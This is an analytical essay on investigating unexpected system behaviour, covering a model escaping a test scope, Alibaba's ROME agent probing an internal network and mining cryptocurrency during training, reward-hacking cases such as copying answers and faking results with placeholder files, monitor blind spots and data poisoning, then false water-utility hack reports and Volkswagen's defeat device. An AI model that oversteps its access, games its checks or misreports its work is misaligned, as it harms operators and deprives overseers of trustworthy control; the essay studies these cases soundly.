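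Both cases also involved more than one organisation, and none of them corrected the assumption. Ariane's partners jointly agreed to omit the new trajectory from the specification, and the supplier built what the specification required. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test network open. The Ariane Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its input values, check each one against the limits of the equipment, and include the trajectory in the specifications and tests.

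Under Anthropic's new rules, which are similar in spirit, testing partners should verify before every evaluation that the network is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and state which systems are in scope. Anthropic also advises them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if the network is open. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and that turns out to be false, it has a reason to treat whatever it finds online as fake.

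An instruction can become less effective during a long task, though. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. The real runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, with up to about 2,000 actions each, so a sentence at the start of the prompt cannot replace checking the network itself.

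## Learning: an AI agent in training that set off a firewall

Unlike the models that Anthropic had told to break into a computer (though not a real company's), an AI agent called ROME began probing a company network and mining cryptocurrency without being told to do anything of the kind. ROME is a language model that writes software and issues commands to a computer. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built it, partly by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. The team attributed the behaviour to this practice, so the case belongs to the last of the five classes, learning.

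### From the firewall to the agent's own commands

The team described the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), its technical report on building ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

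At first the team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider. A break-in was a reasonable guess because criminals often hijack other people's processors to mine cryptocurrency, and training servers have many powerful ones.

But the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several runs. The team compared the firewall's alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs from those episodes showed the agent issuing the commands that produced the traffic. It had probed the internal network, opened a connection that could let an outside computer get past the firewall, and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was requested in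 its prompts or required by its tasks.

The matching times would be weak evidence on their own if the agent was running code most of the day. Suppose there were ten alerts, all while the agent was running code. Chance would produce that result about once in ten million cases if the agent ran code a fifth of the time (0.2^10), but in 35 per cent of cases if it ran code nine-tenths of the time. The team did not publish the figures needed for this calculation, so the command logs are better evidence.

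Someone who saw only the firewall's alerts could not have distinguished the agent's activity from a break-in, because the servers were behaving like hijacked servers. Only the training system's internal records connected the traffic to the agent.

### How practice can reinforce an action nobody requested

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. ROME practised mainly on programming problems with results that tests could check. The team's starting point was a simple method called REINFORCE, which changes the model in proportion to

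R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)

Here τ is one complete attempt, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the model would produce it. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the model to make that attempt more likely. A single reward covers the whole attempt, so when it is positive, training adjusts the model toward repeating every action in the attempt, whether or not that action helped.

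Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, and in four of those attempts it also lists the other machines on the network, which has no effect on the task. By luck, three of those four attempts succeed, and only one of the other four does. Training then makes the agent more likely to list the machines. Over thousands of attempts such luck evens out, so chance is a better explanation for a temporary habit than for a lasting one.

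The ROME team considered rewards for whole attempts too coarse for long tasks. Its method divides each attempt into chunks, which usually end when the agent uses a tool, and assigns credit to each chunk. This should reduce accidental reinforcement, but it does not help with side effects that the score ignores. If a test checks only whether a program works, an attempt that also mined cryptocurrency gets the same score as one that did not.

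An unwanted action can also spread because it actually raises the score, which researchers call reward hacking. During training for *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a coding agent found ways to obtain the reference source code instead of solving the problem. The developers then disabled the commands that let it look through the project's history. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

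Such habits can also appear when they bring no reward. *Tmax* (2026) reports two clear cases, both of which scored zero, in tests of an agent after reinforcement learning. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it read the key from the program. It called this cheating in its written reasoning and submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, replaced them with placeholder files and wrote the results by hand.

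ROME's mining differs from these cases because the team reported no connection between mining and the score, whereas copying a solution has an obvious one. The agent may have picked up the idea before reinforcement learning began. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* notes that the origin of the mining is unclear and that ROME's training data may have included examples of it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that a model already sometimes takes, so examples in the training data and reinforcement learning could both have contributed.

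### What the team's account leaves open

Criminologists Frederic Lemieux and Shadi Abouzeid have studied several AI incidents from 2026 in which agents reached real outside systems. In *Deviant Machines* (2026), they separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. For ROME, the evidence that it acted is fairly good, provided the team read its logs correctly, but there is almost no evidence of why.

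The team did not report how many episodes there were, how long they lasted or what tasks the agent was working on, and it published none of the agent's written reasoning. It also did not say who controlled the outside computer or whose account would have received the mined currency, which would help to rule out a human culprit. An employee could have used the agent to mine on company machines, and so could an outsider who hid instructions in material that the agent read. The team wrote that no prompt had requested the mining, but it did not describe a search for hidden instructions.

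The account also does not explain how the traffic got out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent was supposed to work. The team says its sandbox software limits each environment's network access separately, but the account leaves unclear whether those limits were in place at the time.

The most natural reading is that ROME itself misbehaved, but this is not entirely clear because the paper has no sentence naming both the model and the training stage. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, and it matched the alerts with records from that stage. But it describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, and other models, including Claude, produced some of ROME's training examples.

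News outlets filled some of these gaps themselves. Live Science wrote that the agent mined to get a high score, but the published evidence does not show this. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that powerful AI systems will seek resources such as money and computing power because these are useful for almost any purpose. The team used a vaguer phrase, "instrumental side effects". To support Semafor's stronger reading, the team would need to show, for instance from the agent's written reasoning, that it expected the money or the processors to help with something. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from the press.

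A later post on X, attributed to Alibaba, gave a milder version. It said that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server had simulated a mining program to create something suspicious to investigate, and that everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox. If this was the same incident, the mining was connected to the agent's task and less mysterious than it first seemed. But the post is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes repeated violations, a connection to an outside address and processing power diverted from training.

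The team responded by building safety exercises with hazards hidden in otherwise ordinary tasks. For example, it added malicious files to a software project or steered the agent towards changing protected system files. It then trained the model on examples of such tasks being done safely. This training could well reduce the behaviour without revealing what had caused it.

### How to test the explanation

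Reports about AI agents often leave out the cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Two conflicted with their sources. One was a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

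Wang and colleagues then rebuilt incidents offline to test the causes that the reports had named. Each replication has two versions, identical except that one contains the suspected cause and the other does not. The effect of the cause on a given model is

Pr(harm with the cause) − Pr(harm without it)

One replication recreated an incident from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. The suspected cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with a shared database, but in none of the 15 sessions with a temporary database for tests. This comparison supports the explanation much better than a single rerun, which could not show whether the models would have deleted the data without the shared database.

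Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89 per cent of their 108 replications. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 (86 per cent) involved no attacker, so an agent can often do damage without an attacker's help. The 86 per cent figure doesn't apply to suspicious traffic in general, because they looked only for incidents in which an AI agent had acted.

Their collection excludes research prototypes such as ROME, but the same method would work for it. Reinforcement learning is the suspected cause, so the test would compare copies of the model from before and after that stage on the same tasks in a sealed environment. If only the later copy mined cryptocurrency, the cause would be reinforcement learning, and if both did, it would be earlier training. The team released ROME publicly, but only after the safety exercises, so outsiders would also need the older copies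 to run this test.

Researchers might also need many attempts. Wang and colleagues calculate that when a replication produces no harm in 15 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. If ROME mined in one episode out of 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

### One model, one prompt and 80 answers

Learning is only one kind of non-determinism. Even a model that has stopped learning can answer the same prompt in different ways. Its partly random choice of words is one cause, but there are others.

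Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this with a large Qwen model. The company sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. Yet the requests produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word fragments). Then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

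The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

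A server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after it may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length, because a small early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning.

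Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slows the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. Engineers soon reduced the slowdown, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of about 34 per cent.

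The original server was technically deterministic, since the same set of requests from all its users would have produced the same answers. But a single user doesn't know what the others are asking, so an investigator who has saved the model and the prompt may fail to reproduce an answer, even with the temperature at zero. The investigator should not take the difference as a sign of tampering.

### New models from the same recipe, and models that keep changing

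Training adds further variation, because developers who train a model twice with the same program and data can get two different models. The order of the examples is often random. In reinforcement learning, the agent trains on its own attempts, so a lucky early attempt can influence what it tries later.

To measure this properly, researchers would repeat the same training several times, changing only the random choices, and count how often the finished models behave differently. The ROME team's account of the incident includes no such comparison, so it doesn't show whether a second model trained the same way would also have mined cryptocurrency.

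An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows that very small numerical differences can affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the agent's attempts and another updates the model, and the two round numbers slightly differently. When the company ignored this difference, the agent's reward collapsed partway through training, but training went smoothly when it corrected for the difference or removed it. The runs deliberately used different methods, so they do not measure how far identical runs would drift apart.

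A third kind of variation occurs when a single agent changes as it learns, which is closest to what Cioroaica and colleagues had in mind. The coding agent in *Agent Lightning v1.0* solved 41.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks, before training, and 56.4 per cent after 208 training steps. It went from 209 solved problems to 282, so at least 73 results changed. The number could be much higher. If the agent had also forgotten how to solve 20 of the original 209, it would have had to learn 93 new ones to reach the same score, and 113 results would have changed. These figures come from training, but an agent that keeps learning while in use could change in the same way.

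To replay an incident, investigators need different records for each kind of variation:

| What varies | What stays the same | Records needed for a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one model | The model and the prompt | Batch sizes, hardware and software versions, and any random numbers |
| Models from repeated training | The training program, data and settings | A copy of each finished model |
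| One agent over time | The agent's name and purpose | A dated copy of every version |

### Two driving models that are both right 95 per cent of the time

Even when an update leaves an agent's accuracy unchanged, its individual decisions can differ a good deal. Suppose a car's software repeatedly decides whether to brake, yes or no. The old version of its model is right 95 per cent of the time, and so is the new one. If their errors are independent, 10,000 decisions divide up like this on average:

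| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,025 | 475 |
| Old version wrong | 475 | 25 |

The versions disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, a monitor that used the old version as its standard would raise 950 alarms, although the car was no less accurate than before. Half of those alarms would be false because the new version was right. The monitor would raise no alarm in the 25 cases where both versions made the same mistake.

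Real versions usually share much of their training data and are likely to share some of their errors, so they should disagree less often. Two versions that are each 95 per cent accurate can disagree anywhere from zero per cent of the time, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 10 per cent, if they never make the same one.

The monitor also raises alarms when the new version is better. If the new version is right 97 per cent of the time and the errors are again independent, the two versions disagree on 7.7 per cent of decisions. That produces 770 alarms in 10,000 decisions, and in 485 of them the new version has corrected a mistake made by the old one.

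A planted fault could easily get lost among so many alarms. The hypothetical agent ignores pedestrians at one crossing in 100,000. With two equally accurate versions, the monitor would raise about 9,500 alarms over 100,000 decisions, and at most one would concern the planted fault. Engineers could update the monitor along with the agent, as they would have to do with a digital twin, but an exact copy of the new version would include the fault.

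There is little public evidence of this effect in real cars. The closest case is Uber's rerun of the sensor data from the Tempe crash, in which a later version of the software braked in time. But that version differed in many ways, so the rerun does not show what retraining alone would have done.

### "It is still learning" as an excuse

People expect a learning agent's behavior to change, so a dishonest supplier can explain away almost anything the agent does as learning. If a delivery robot starts taking a detour past a competitor's warehouse, the supplier can say that it is trying out new routes. That might be true, but the same explanation would fit nearly any other route, so it is of little use to an investigator.

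In 2022, Cioroaica and colleagues thought it very likely that someone would eventually slip a deliberate fault into a system along with an update. An attacker can use the update to get in, and others have a reason not to look closely because they expect the system to change.

An attacker may not need to write malicious code. Someone who adds a few carefully chosen examples to the training data, or secretly changes what earns a reward, can cause the agent to learn malicious behaviour during training. The supplier could then truthfully say that the agent had learned it. ROME's mining would have looked much the same if an employee had arranged for it to be rewarded.

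The excuse that an agent learned its behaviour is more useful when the supplier has to be specific. If an agent really learned to brake later at a certain junction, the supplier should be able to say when and in which version the change appeared, and which data or rewards probably produced it. Engineers can then remove those data or rewards, retrain the agent and see whether the behaviour disappears.

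One clean result would not be enough to blame the suspicious data, because repeated training can produce different models. Suppose the fault appears in half of all training runs, whether or not the data is present. A single retraining without the data would then appear to fix the fault half the time. Five clean runs in a row would happen by luck only about 3 per cent of the time, so they would be good evidence that the data was responsible. The investigators would still have to find out who added the data and why.

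## Accidents reported as attacks: two American water utilities

Alibaba's team at first suspected an intruder, but it checked its own records before publishing anything. Officials at two American water utilities reported attacks before they had ruled out innocent explanations. Both utilities used conventional control systems rather than smart agents. These systems, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), let staff monitor and adjust pumps and chemical doses on a screen, sometimes from home. The investigations still show how people mistake a harmless deviation for an attack.

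### A burned-out pump near Springfield

In early November 2011, a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District near Springfield, Illinois. *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011) describes how a computer repairman searched the control system's logs on 8 November and found a five-month-old login from a Russian internet address. The username beside the address belonged to Jim Mimlitz, whose small company had helped set up the system.

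The district told the US Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, and the news reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center. This is a fusion centre, where state police and federal agencies pool information about threats. On 10 November, the centre sent out a report entitled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". KrebsOnSecurity (2011) later published passages from it. The reasoning behind the report had five steps:

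| Step | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone logged in from Russia under Mimlitz's username. | This was true. |
| 2. It was not Mimlitz, so a hacker had his password. | It was Mimlitz, on a family holiday. The district had phoned to ask him to look at some stored data, and he did not mention where he was. |
| 3. The hacker had taken the password from the software supplier, along with those of other customers. | Federal investigators found no evidence that anyone had stolen passwords. |
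| 4. Two or three months of glitches in remote access were connected with the intrusion. | Mimlitz blamed changes that another contractor had made about a year earlier. |
| 5. The intruder switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. | According to Mimlitz, the logs showed no such switching. An inspector found that the pump had failed from physical and mechanical problems over time. |

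The reasoning first failed at step 2, when someone assumed that Mimlitz could not have been in Russia and nobody phoned him to check. Zetter could not establish whether the repairman or the centre made this assumption first. Step 3 depended entirely on this assumption. Step 5 was a separate mistake, because even a real break-in in June would not have explained a broken pump in November without some record of what the intruder had done to the pump.

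A chain of guesses like this is weak even if each guess is reasonable. Suppose each of steps 2 to 5 is 70 per cent likely if the steps before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent.

The way the repairman found the login also made it look more important than it was. He was searching months of records for something odd that might explain the pump's failure. Suppose one small utility in ten has a contractor who logs in from abroad at least once in five months. Searching five months of records after each of 100 ordinary pump failures would turn up a foreign login in about ten cases, none of them connected with the failure.

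Step 5 may have begun when a report that a faulty pump kept turning on and off was misunderstood, somewhere between the district and the centre, to mean that somebody kept turning the control system on and off. Weinstein's *Panic over "cyberattack" on water plant caused by already failing pump* quotes a Washington Post article which reported that the pump had been turning on and off before it failed, and that it had malfunctioned several times in recent years.

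Mimlitz told Zetter that a single phone call would have cleared everything up. A guilty contractor would also have offered an innocent explanation, but the district could have checked Mimlitz's with its own employee, who had asked him to log in.

### How investigators corrected the report

Joe Weiss, a consultant on control-system security, obtained the report and passed its contents to journalists, who described the incident as the first foreign cyberattack to damage American infrastructure. ICS-CERT, the federal team that then handled security incidents in industrial control systems, learned of the report on 16 November. It found nothing in a first log file to support the claims, so it sent people to the site with the FBI to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, found no evidence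 of an intrusion. In its December newsletter, ICS-CERT (2011) added that it had accounted for all the foreign traffic and that an independent inspector had examined the pump.

In SC Media's *Illinois water pump failure not a cyberattack*, Weiss objected that control systems keep few security records, so nobody had shown that an attack did not happen either. This is a fair warning about control systems in general, but it carries less weight here because Mimlitz said that this system logged everything. Investigators also had a named person who explained the login and an inspector who explained the pump failure.

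Nobody accepted responsibility for the report. The state police, who run the centre, said that federal and other agencies had compiled it. The Department of Homeland Security replied that six of its offices would have had to approve a report of its own. According to the Associated Press (2011), the centre meant its reports as raw, inconclusive information, but the published passages state as fact that the repairman had "determined" that someone had hacked the system. They qualify only the claim that passwords were stolen from the supplier, with the words "It is believed".

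### A chemical setting in Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that somebody had taken control of his computer. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office gave the details in a press release, *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021). A remote user had connected briefly at 8:00 am, which worried nobody because supervisors often did so. At 1:30 pm, the operator watched a remote user open several functions and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, which controls the water's acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately changed it back.

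The water remained safe. City officials said that the change would have taken more than a day to reach any customers, and that rising alkalinity would have set off alarms before then. ASCE (2021) reported that the city blocked remote access and then called the sheriff. The sheriff brought in the FBI and the Secret Service.

On Monday, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri told the press, "Someone hacked into the system, not just once but twice". He had no suspect and did not know whether the hacker was in the United States, according to Connecticut Public's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021). Oldsmar is about 12 miles from the stadium that had hosted the Super Bowl the day before, and news outlets around the world reported the story.

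Two years later, in March 2023, Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, contradicted that account at a conference, calling the incident a "non-event" that lasted two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) quotes him as saying that the FBI investigated for four months and found no evidence of outside access. He said the bureau thought it likely that the operator who noticed the change had made it himself by "banging on his keyboard". Braithwaite believed the operator had probably not realised this and had acted properly in reporting what he saw.

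When journalists then questioned the FBI, it said it had been "not able to confirm" that a "targeted cyber intrusion" had started the incident, Bay News 9 (2023) reported. The FBI did not say when it had finished investigating, whether it had told the city its results, or why it had not published them. The sheriff's office said its own case was still open.

### Three explanations for Oldsmar

The FBI's statement is narrower than Braithwaite's account. In it, the FBI did not blame the operator or rule out every kind of intrusion, since an intruder might have found the plant by chance. Braithwaite was also repeating what others had told him, and he had been responsible for the plant. At the 2021 press conference, he had stood near the sheriff and said that the city had disabled the program used to make the change.

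CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* describes a third possibility, from an early analysis by WaterISAC, an organisation that shares security information among water utilities. An authorised user might have meant to change the setting from 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of the two zeros left over from 100 would give 11,100, and so would accidentally pressing the 1 key twice in front of 100.

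| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider broke in | The operator described a remote user, and the plant had weak password security and outdated Windows software | The FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion |
| A colleague working remotely mistyped | The operator described a remote user, and supervisors often connected | No colleague has publicly come forward |
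| The operator mistyped | Braithwaite's account of the FBI's theory | The operator described someone else opening several functions |

The weak security and a leak of passwords for Oldsmar accounts, which surfaced days before the incident, show that an outsider could have got in, but not that one did. The typing theory also leaves this open, because it explains the number but not who typed it.

A complete record of remote connections at 1:30 pm would help narrow down who changed the setting. If nobody was connected, it was the operator or someone else in the plant. Otherwise, the account and address might show whether the person connected was a colleague. Neither the FBI nor the sheriff appears to have published such a record. On the public evidence, an accident looks more likely than an attack, mainly because the FBI had access to the plant's computers and still could not confirm an intrusion.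 But this is less certain than the cause of the Springfield pump failure, which has been established.

### Why one case took two weeks and the other two years

The Oldsmar officials had better grounds for suspicion than the centre did in the Springfield case. By the operator's account, the remote access and the dangerous change in Oldsmar happened at the same moment. In Springfield, the remote access came five months before the pump failure, and that gap should have made the centre doubt that the two were connected.

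The access records also differed. The Springfield log contained the most useful clue, a username, from the beginning, but the centre treated it as proof of theft instead of calling its owner. According to Braithwaite, the Oldsmar detectives learned that five computers had remote access so that a consultant could use them, and assumed an attacker had come in that way.

Investigators in the Springfield case spoke to Mimlitz for nearly four hours, but only after the story had become national news. In Oldsmar, the main witness may also have caused the incident without knowing it. It is not publicly known when anyone first asked him about his keystrokes. Asking such a question requires care, because workers who expect to lose their jobs over a mistake have good reason not to report the next one. Oldsmar did not fire the operator, and other speakers at the 2023 conference agreed with that decision.

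WaterISAC and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, raised innocent or less dramatic explanations for Oldsmar early on. Two days after the press conference, Krebs told Congress that the culprit could be an insider or a foreign actor. HSToday quotes his advice not to "immediately jump to a conclusion" about a sophisticated foreign adversary. The day after his testimony, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from CISA and other agencies, still presented unauthorised access by "unidentified cyber actors" as a fact.

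Officials publicly corrected the Springfield report after 13 days. The FBI first publicly expressed doubt about Oldsmar after 26 months, and only because reporters had asked about Braithwaite's remarks. ICS-CERT said it did not normally name the organisations it helped, but made an exception for Springfield because unconfirmed information had already leaked. Without that exception, the story of a Russian hacker might also have lasted much longer.

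### What a false report costs

A false report takes up investigators' time and can hurt the people it concerns. Braithwaite said his staff felt accused of being criminals and found the investigations exhausting.

Reporting an accident as an attack can also lead to the wrong repair. If an attacker changed the dose in Oldsmar, the plant needed better passwords and fewer ways into its computer system, but if somebody mistyped, it needed software that requires confirmation of a setting more than 100 times the usual one. The software accepted a wide range because the plant's groundwater varies, but it could still have included that step. Tightening security was good advice either way because the weaknesses were real, but it would not have prevented a typing error.

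Later work also relies on first reports. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) used public accounts of Oldsmar to teach utilities how to recognise an attack early. It identified 23 signs of the supposed attack, 21 of them before the dose changed, and judged 20 of those easy to notice. For example, staff might have seen unusual logins, remote connections and a moving cursor. But the laboratory noted that supervisors regularly connected from home. If there was no attacker, some of these signs were ordinary work, and monitoring for them would raise false alarms at any plant with remote staff.

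Politicians also used both incidents. In Time's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not*, Representative Jim Langevin, who had a bill on utility security before Congress, called the "potential attack" in Illinois a wakeup call. The head of CISA cited Oldsmar in 2022 in support of a $1 billion grant programme. An accident is poor evidence of how often hackers attack water plants, though the programme may well have been worthwhile.

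Braithwaite recalled other city managers thanking him for months because their requests for security money were easily approved after the incident. That money could protect their cities against real attackers, whether or not Oldsmar had been attacked.

### The case for reporting early

Some attacks on water systems are real. Fortune (2024) reported that hackers had caused the water system in Muleshoe, Texas, to overflow before officials took manual control. In nearby Hale Center, the city manager counted 37,000 attempts to log in to the firewall in four days. The city unplugged the system and ran it by hand.

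According to Cyber Security Summit (2019), Russian attackers broke into Illinois's voter registration database in June 2016, and staff took three weeks to discover them. The attackers viewed up to 200,000 records. Staff were slow to detect the intrusion rather than waiting for proof of it, but a utility that waits three weeks to act on a suspicion gives an intruder the same amount of time.

Weiss made the best argument for early warning in the Springfield case. If hackers had really stolen passwords from a supplier, its other customers were in danger and could protect themselves only if someone told them. In CIO's *FAQ*, he says he waited days for officials to warn those customers before he went to the press. He also feared that the public rebuttal would make state centres keep future suspicions to themselves. That would do lasting harm, because one centre's unexplained login may match another's.

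Publicly doubting a reported attack can also encourage hackers. After federal officials played down the Springfield report, a hacker calling himself "pr0f" posted images that appeared to show access to the controls of a water system in South Houston, Texas. In KrebsOnSecurity's view, the officials' cautious response had encouraged him.

The critics of the Springfield report were not asking officials to withhold information until they had proof. Michael Assante, a former security chief at the North American electric reliability organisation, warned at the time that first reports of cyber incidents in control systems often prove inaccurate, but said this one would hold important lessons if most of it was right. Weiss himself told Zetter he was shocked that the centre had checked nothing and had not marked the report as preliminary.

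Protective steps need much less evidence than an accusation. Suppose that closing remote access for a week costs a utility $2,000 in extra journeys, and that an intruder would do $1 million of damage in that time. Closing it is then worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is above 0.2 per cent. Oldsmar blocked remote access before it called the sheriff, which was sensible whether the cause was an attack or an accident. Publicly announcing that somebody had tried to poison the city required far better evidence.

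The Illinois centre could have warned other utilities on 10 November without claiming that a hacker was involved. It knew that someone had used a contractor's account from Russia in June, that a pump had failed in November, and that nobody had yet spoken to the contractor. A report limited to those three facts would have given the supplier's other customers a reason to change their passwords, and the third fact would have prompted somebody to call the contractor.

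## Deliberate behaviour explained as a fault: Volkswagen's diesel cars and Newag's trains

At the two water utilities, officials announced attacks that had probably not happened. Volkswagen, by contrast, spent more than a year blaming technical problems when its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, although its own engineers had written software that fully cleaned the exhaust only during a test. In Poland, computer experts accuse the train manufacturer Newag of programming its trains to fail in other companies' workshops, which Newag denies.

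### How the cars recognised a test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice covered about 482,000 Volkswagen and Audi cars with four-cylinder diesel engines, from model years 2009 to 2015. An estimated 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and asthma attacks.

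Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, explained the mechanism to Congress three weeks later, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016). Engine software works from a calibration, a set of stored values that determine, for example, how much fuel to inject. Volkswagen's cars had two calibrations. When a car detected a test, it switched to one that kept the emission controls working. In normal driving it used the other, which turned the controls off or greatly weakened them.

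Grundler listed four of the signals that the software used. A laboratory test is easy to recognise from them because the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds:

| Signal | What happens in a laboratory test | Ordinary use in running an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the steering wheel | It hardly moves | None that is obvious |
| Vehicle speed | It follows the schedule | Matching power to demand |
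| How long the engine has run | It fits the length of the schedule | Managing the warm-up |
| Barometric pressure | It stays nearly constant | Adjusting for thinner air at altitude |

Such a program needs little more than one extra conditional statement. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) illustrates this with a toy controller that reads the throttle position and calculates how much urea solution to inject into the exhaust to break down NOx. One version always calculates the dose in the same way. A second version, written to cheat, uses that calculation only under the conditions of the laboratory test, so an inspector who runs only that test cannot tell the two apart.

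A typical logic bomb does harm when its condition is met, whereas the software in Volkswagen's cars made them comply with the federal emissions standard when its condition, an official test, was met. The rest of the time, on the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed.

### Sixteen months of technical explanations

Official tests had missed this for years. In May 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat had emitted far too much NOx on the road, according to a staff memo for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing on “Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations”* (2015).

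When the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked for an explanation, Volkswagen answered that the cause could be "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions". This was possible, since real driving includes hills, cold mornings and traffic jams that a short laboratory test leaves out. Grundler called the reasons plausible. Some were chemical and some physical, and they changed over the months until the company settled on how the cars ran at different temperatures and on the sensors that controlled dosing.

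In December 2014 Volkswagen began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars to install new software. The recall made its explanation testable, because if temperature and dosing were the cause, the repaired cars should be clean on the road. California let the recall proceed but said it would check the result. From May 2015, CARB tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found only limited improvement.

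CARB's tests ruled out the explanation on which Volkswagen had based its recall. The failure of the recall would not have proved deceit by itself. Waymo's software update of June 2026 also failed to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and nobody suspects the company of intending this.

The cars' equipment also made a shared technical fault unlikely. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, NOx emissions were too high both in older cars, which capture NOx in a trap, and in newer ones, which treat it with urea. Two such different systems would be unlikely to both work in the laboratory and fail on the road by coincidence, even if both were badly designed.

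CARB shared its results on 8 July 2015. In the technical meetings that followed, Volkswagen disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second calibration, meant to run only during official tests. In August the two agencies refused to certify the 2016 diesel models until the company explained the emissions, and it could not sell the cars without certificates. On 3 September, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed what amounted to a defeat device, the legal term for a device that weakens emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason.

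### Who was giving the explanations

Some of the people who passed on the innocent explanation may not have known it was false. Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, testified that he had not known about the defeat device when the recall began. He had received three technical explanations from Germany and understood none of them. The engine department in Germany had investigated the university's findings and developed the recall software, and engineers in Germany had also caused the discrepancy.

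A company spokesman's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence. The regulators were right to rely on measurements, which did not depend on what anyone in the American office believed.

Volkswagen first blamed the affair on a couple of rogue software engineers. Representative Chris Collins, an engineer himself, argued that if two programmers had suddenly solved a problem that had defeated the rest of the company, their managers would have asked how they did it and tried to patent the method.

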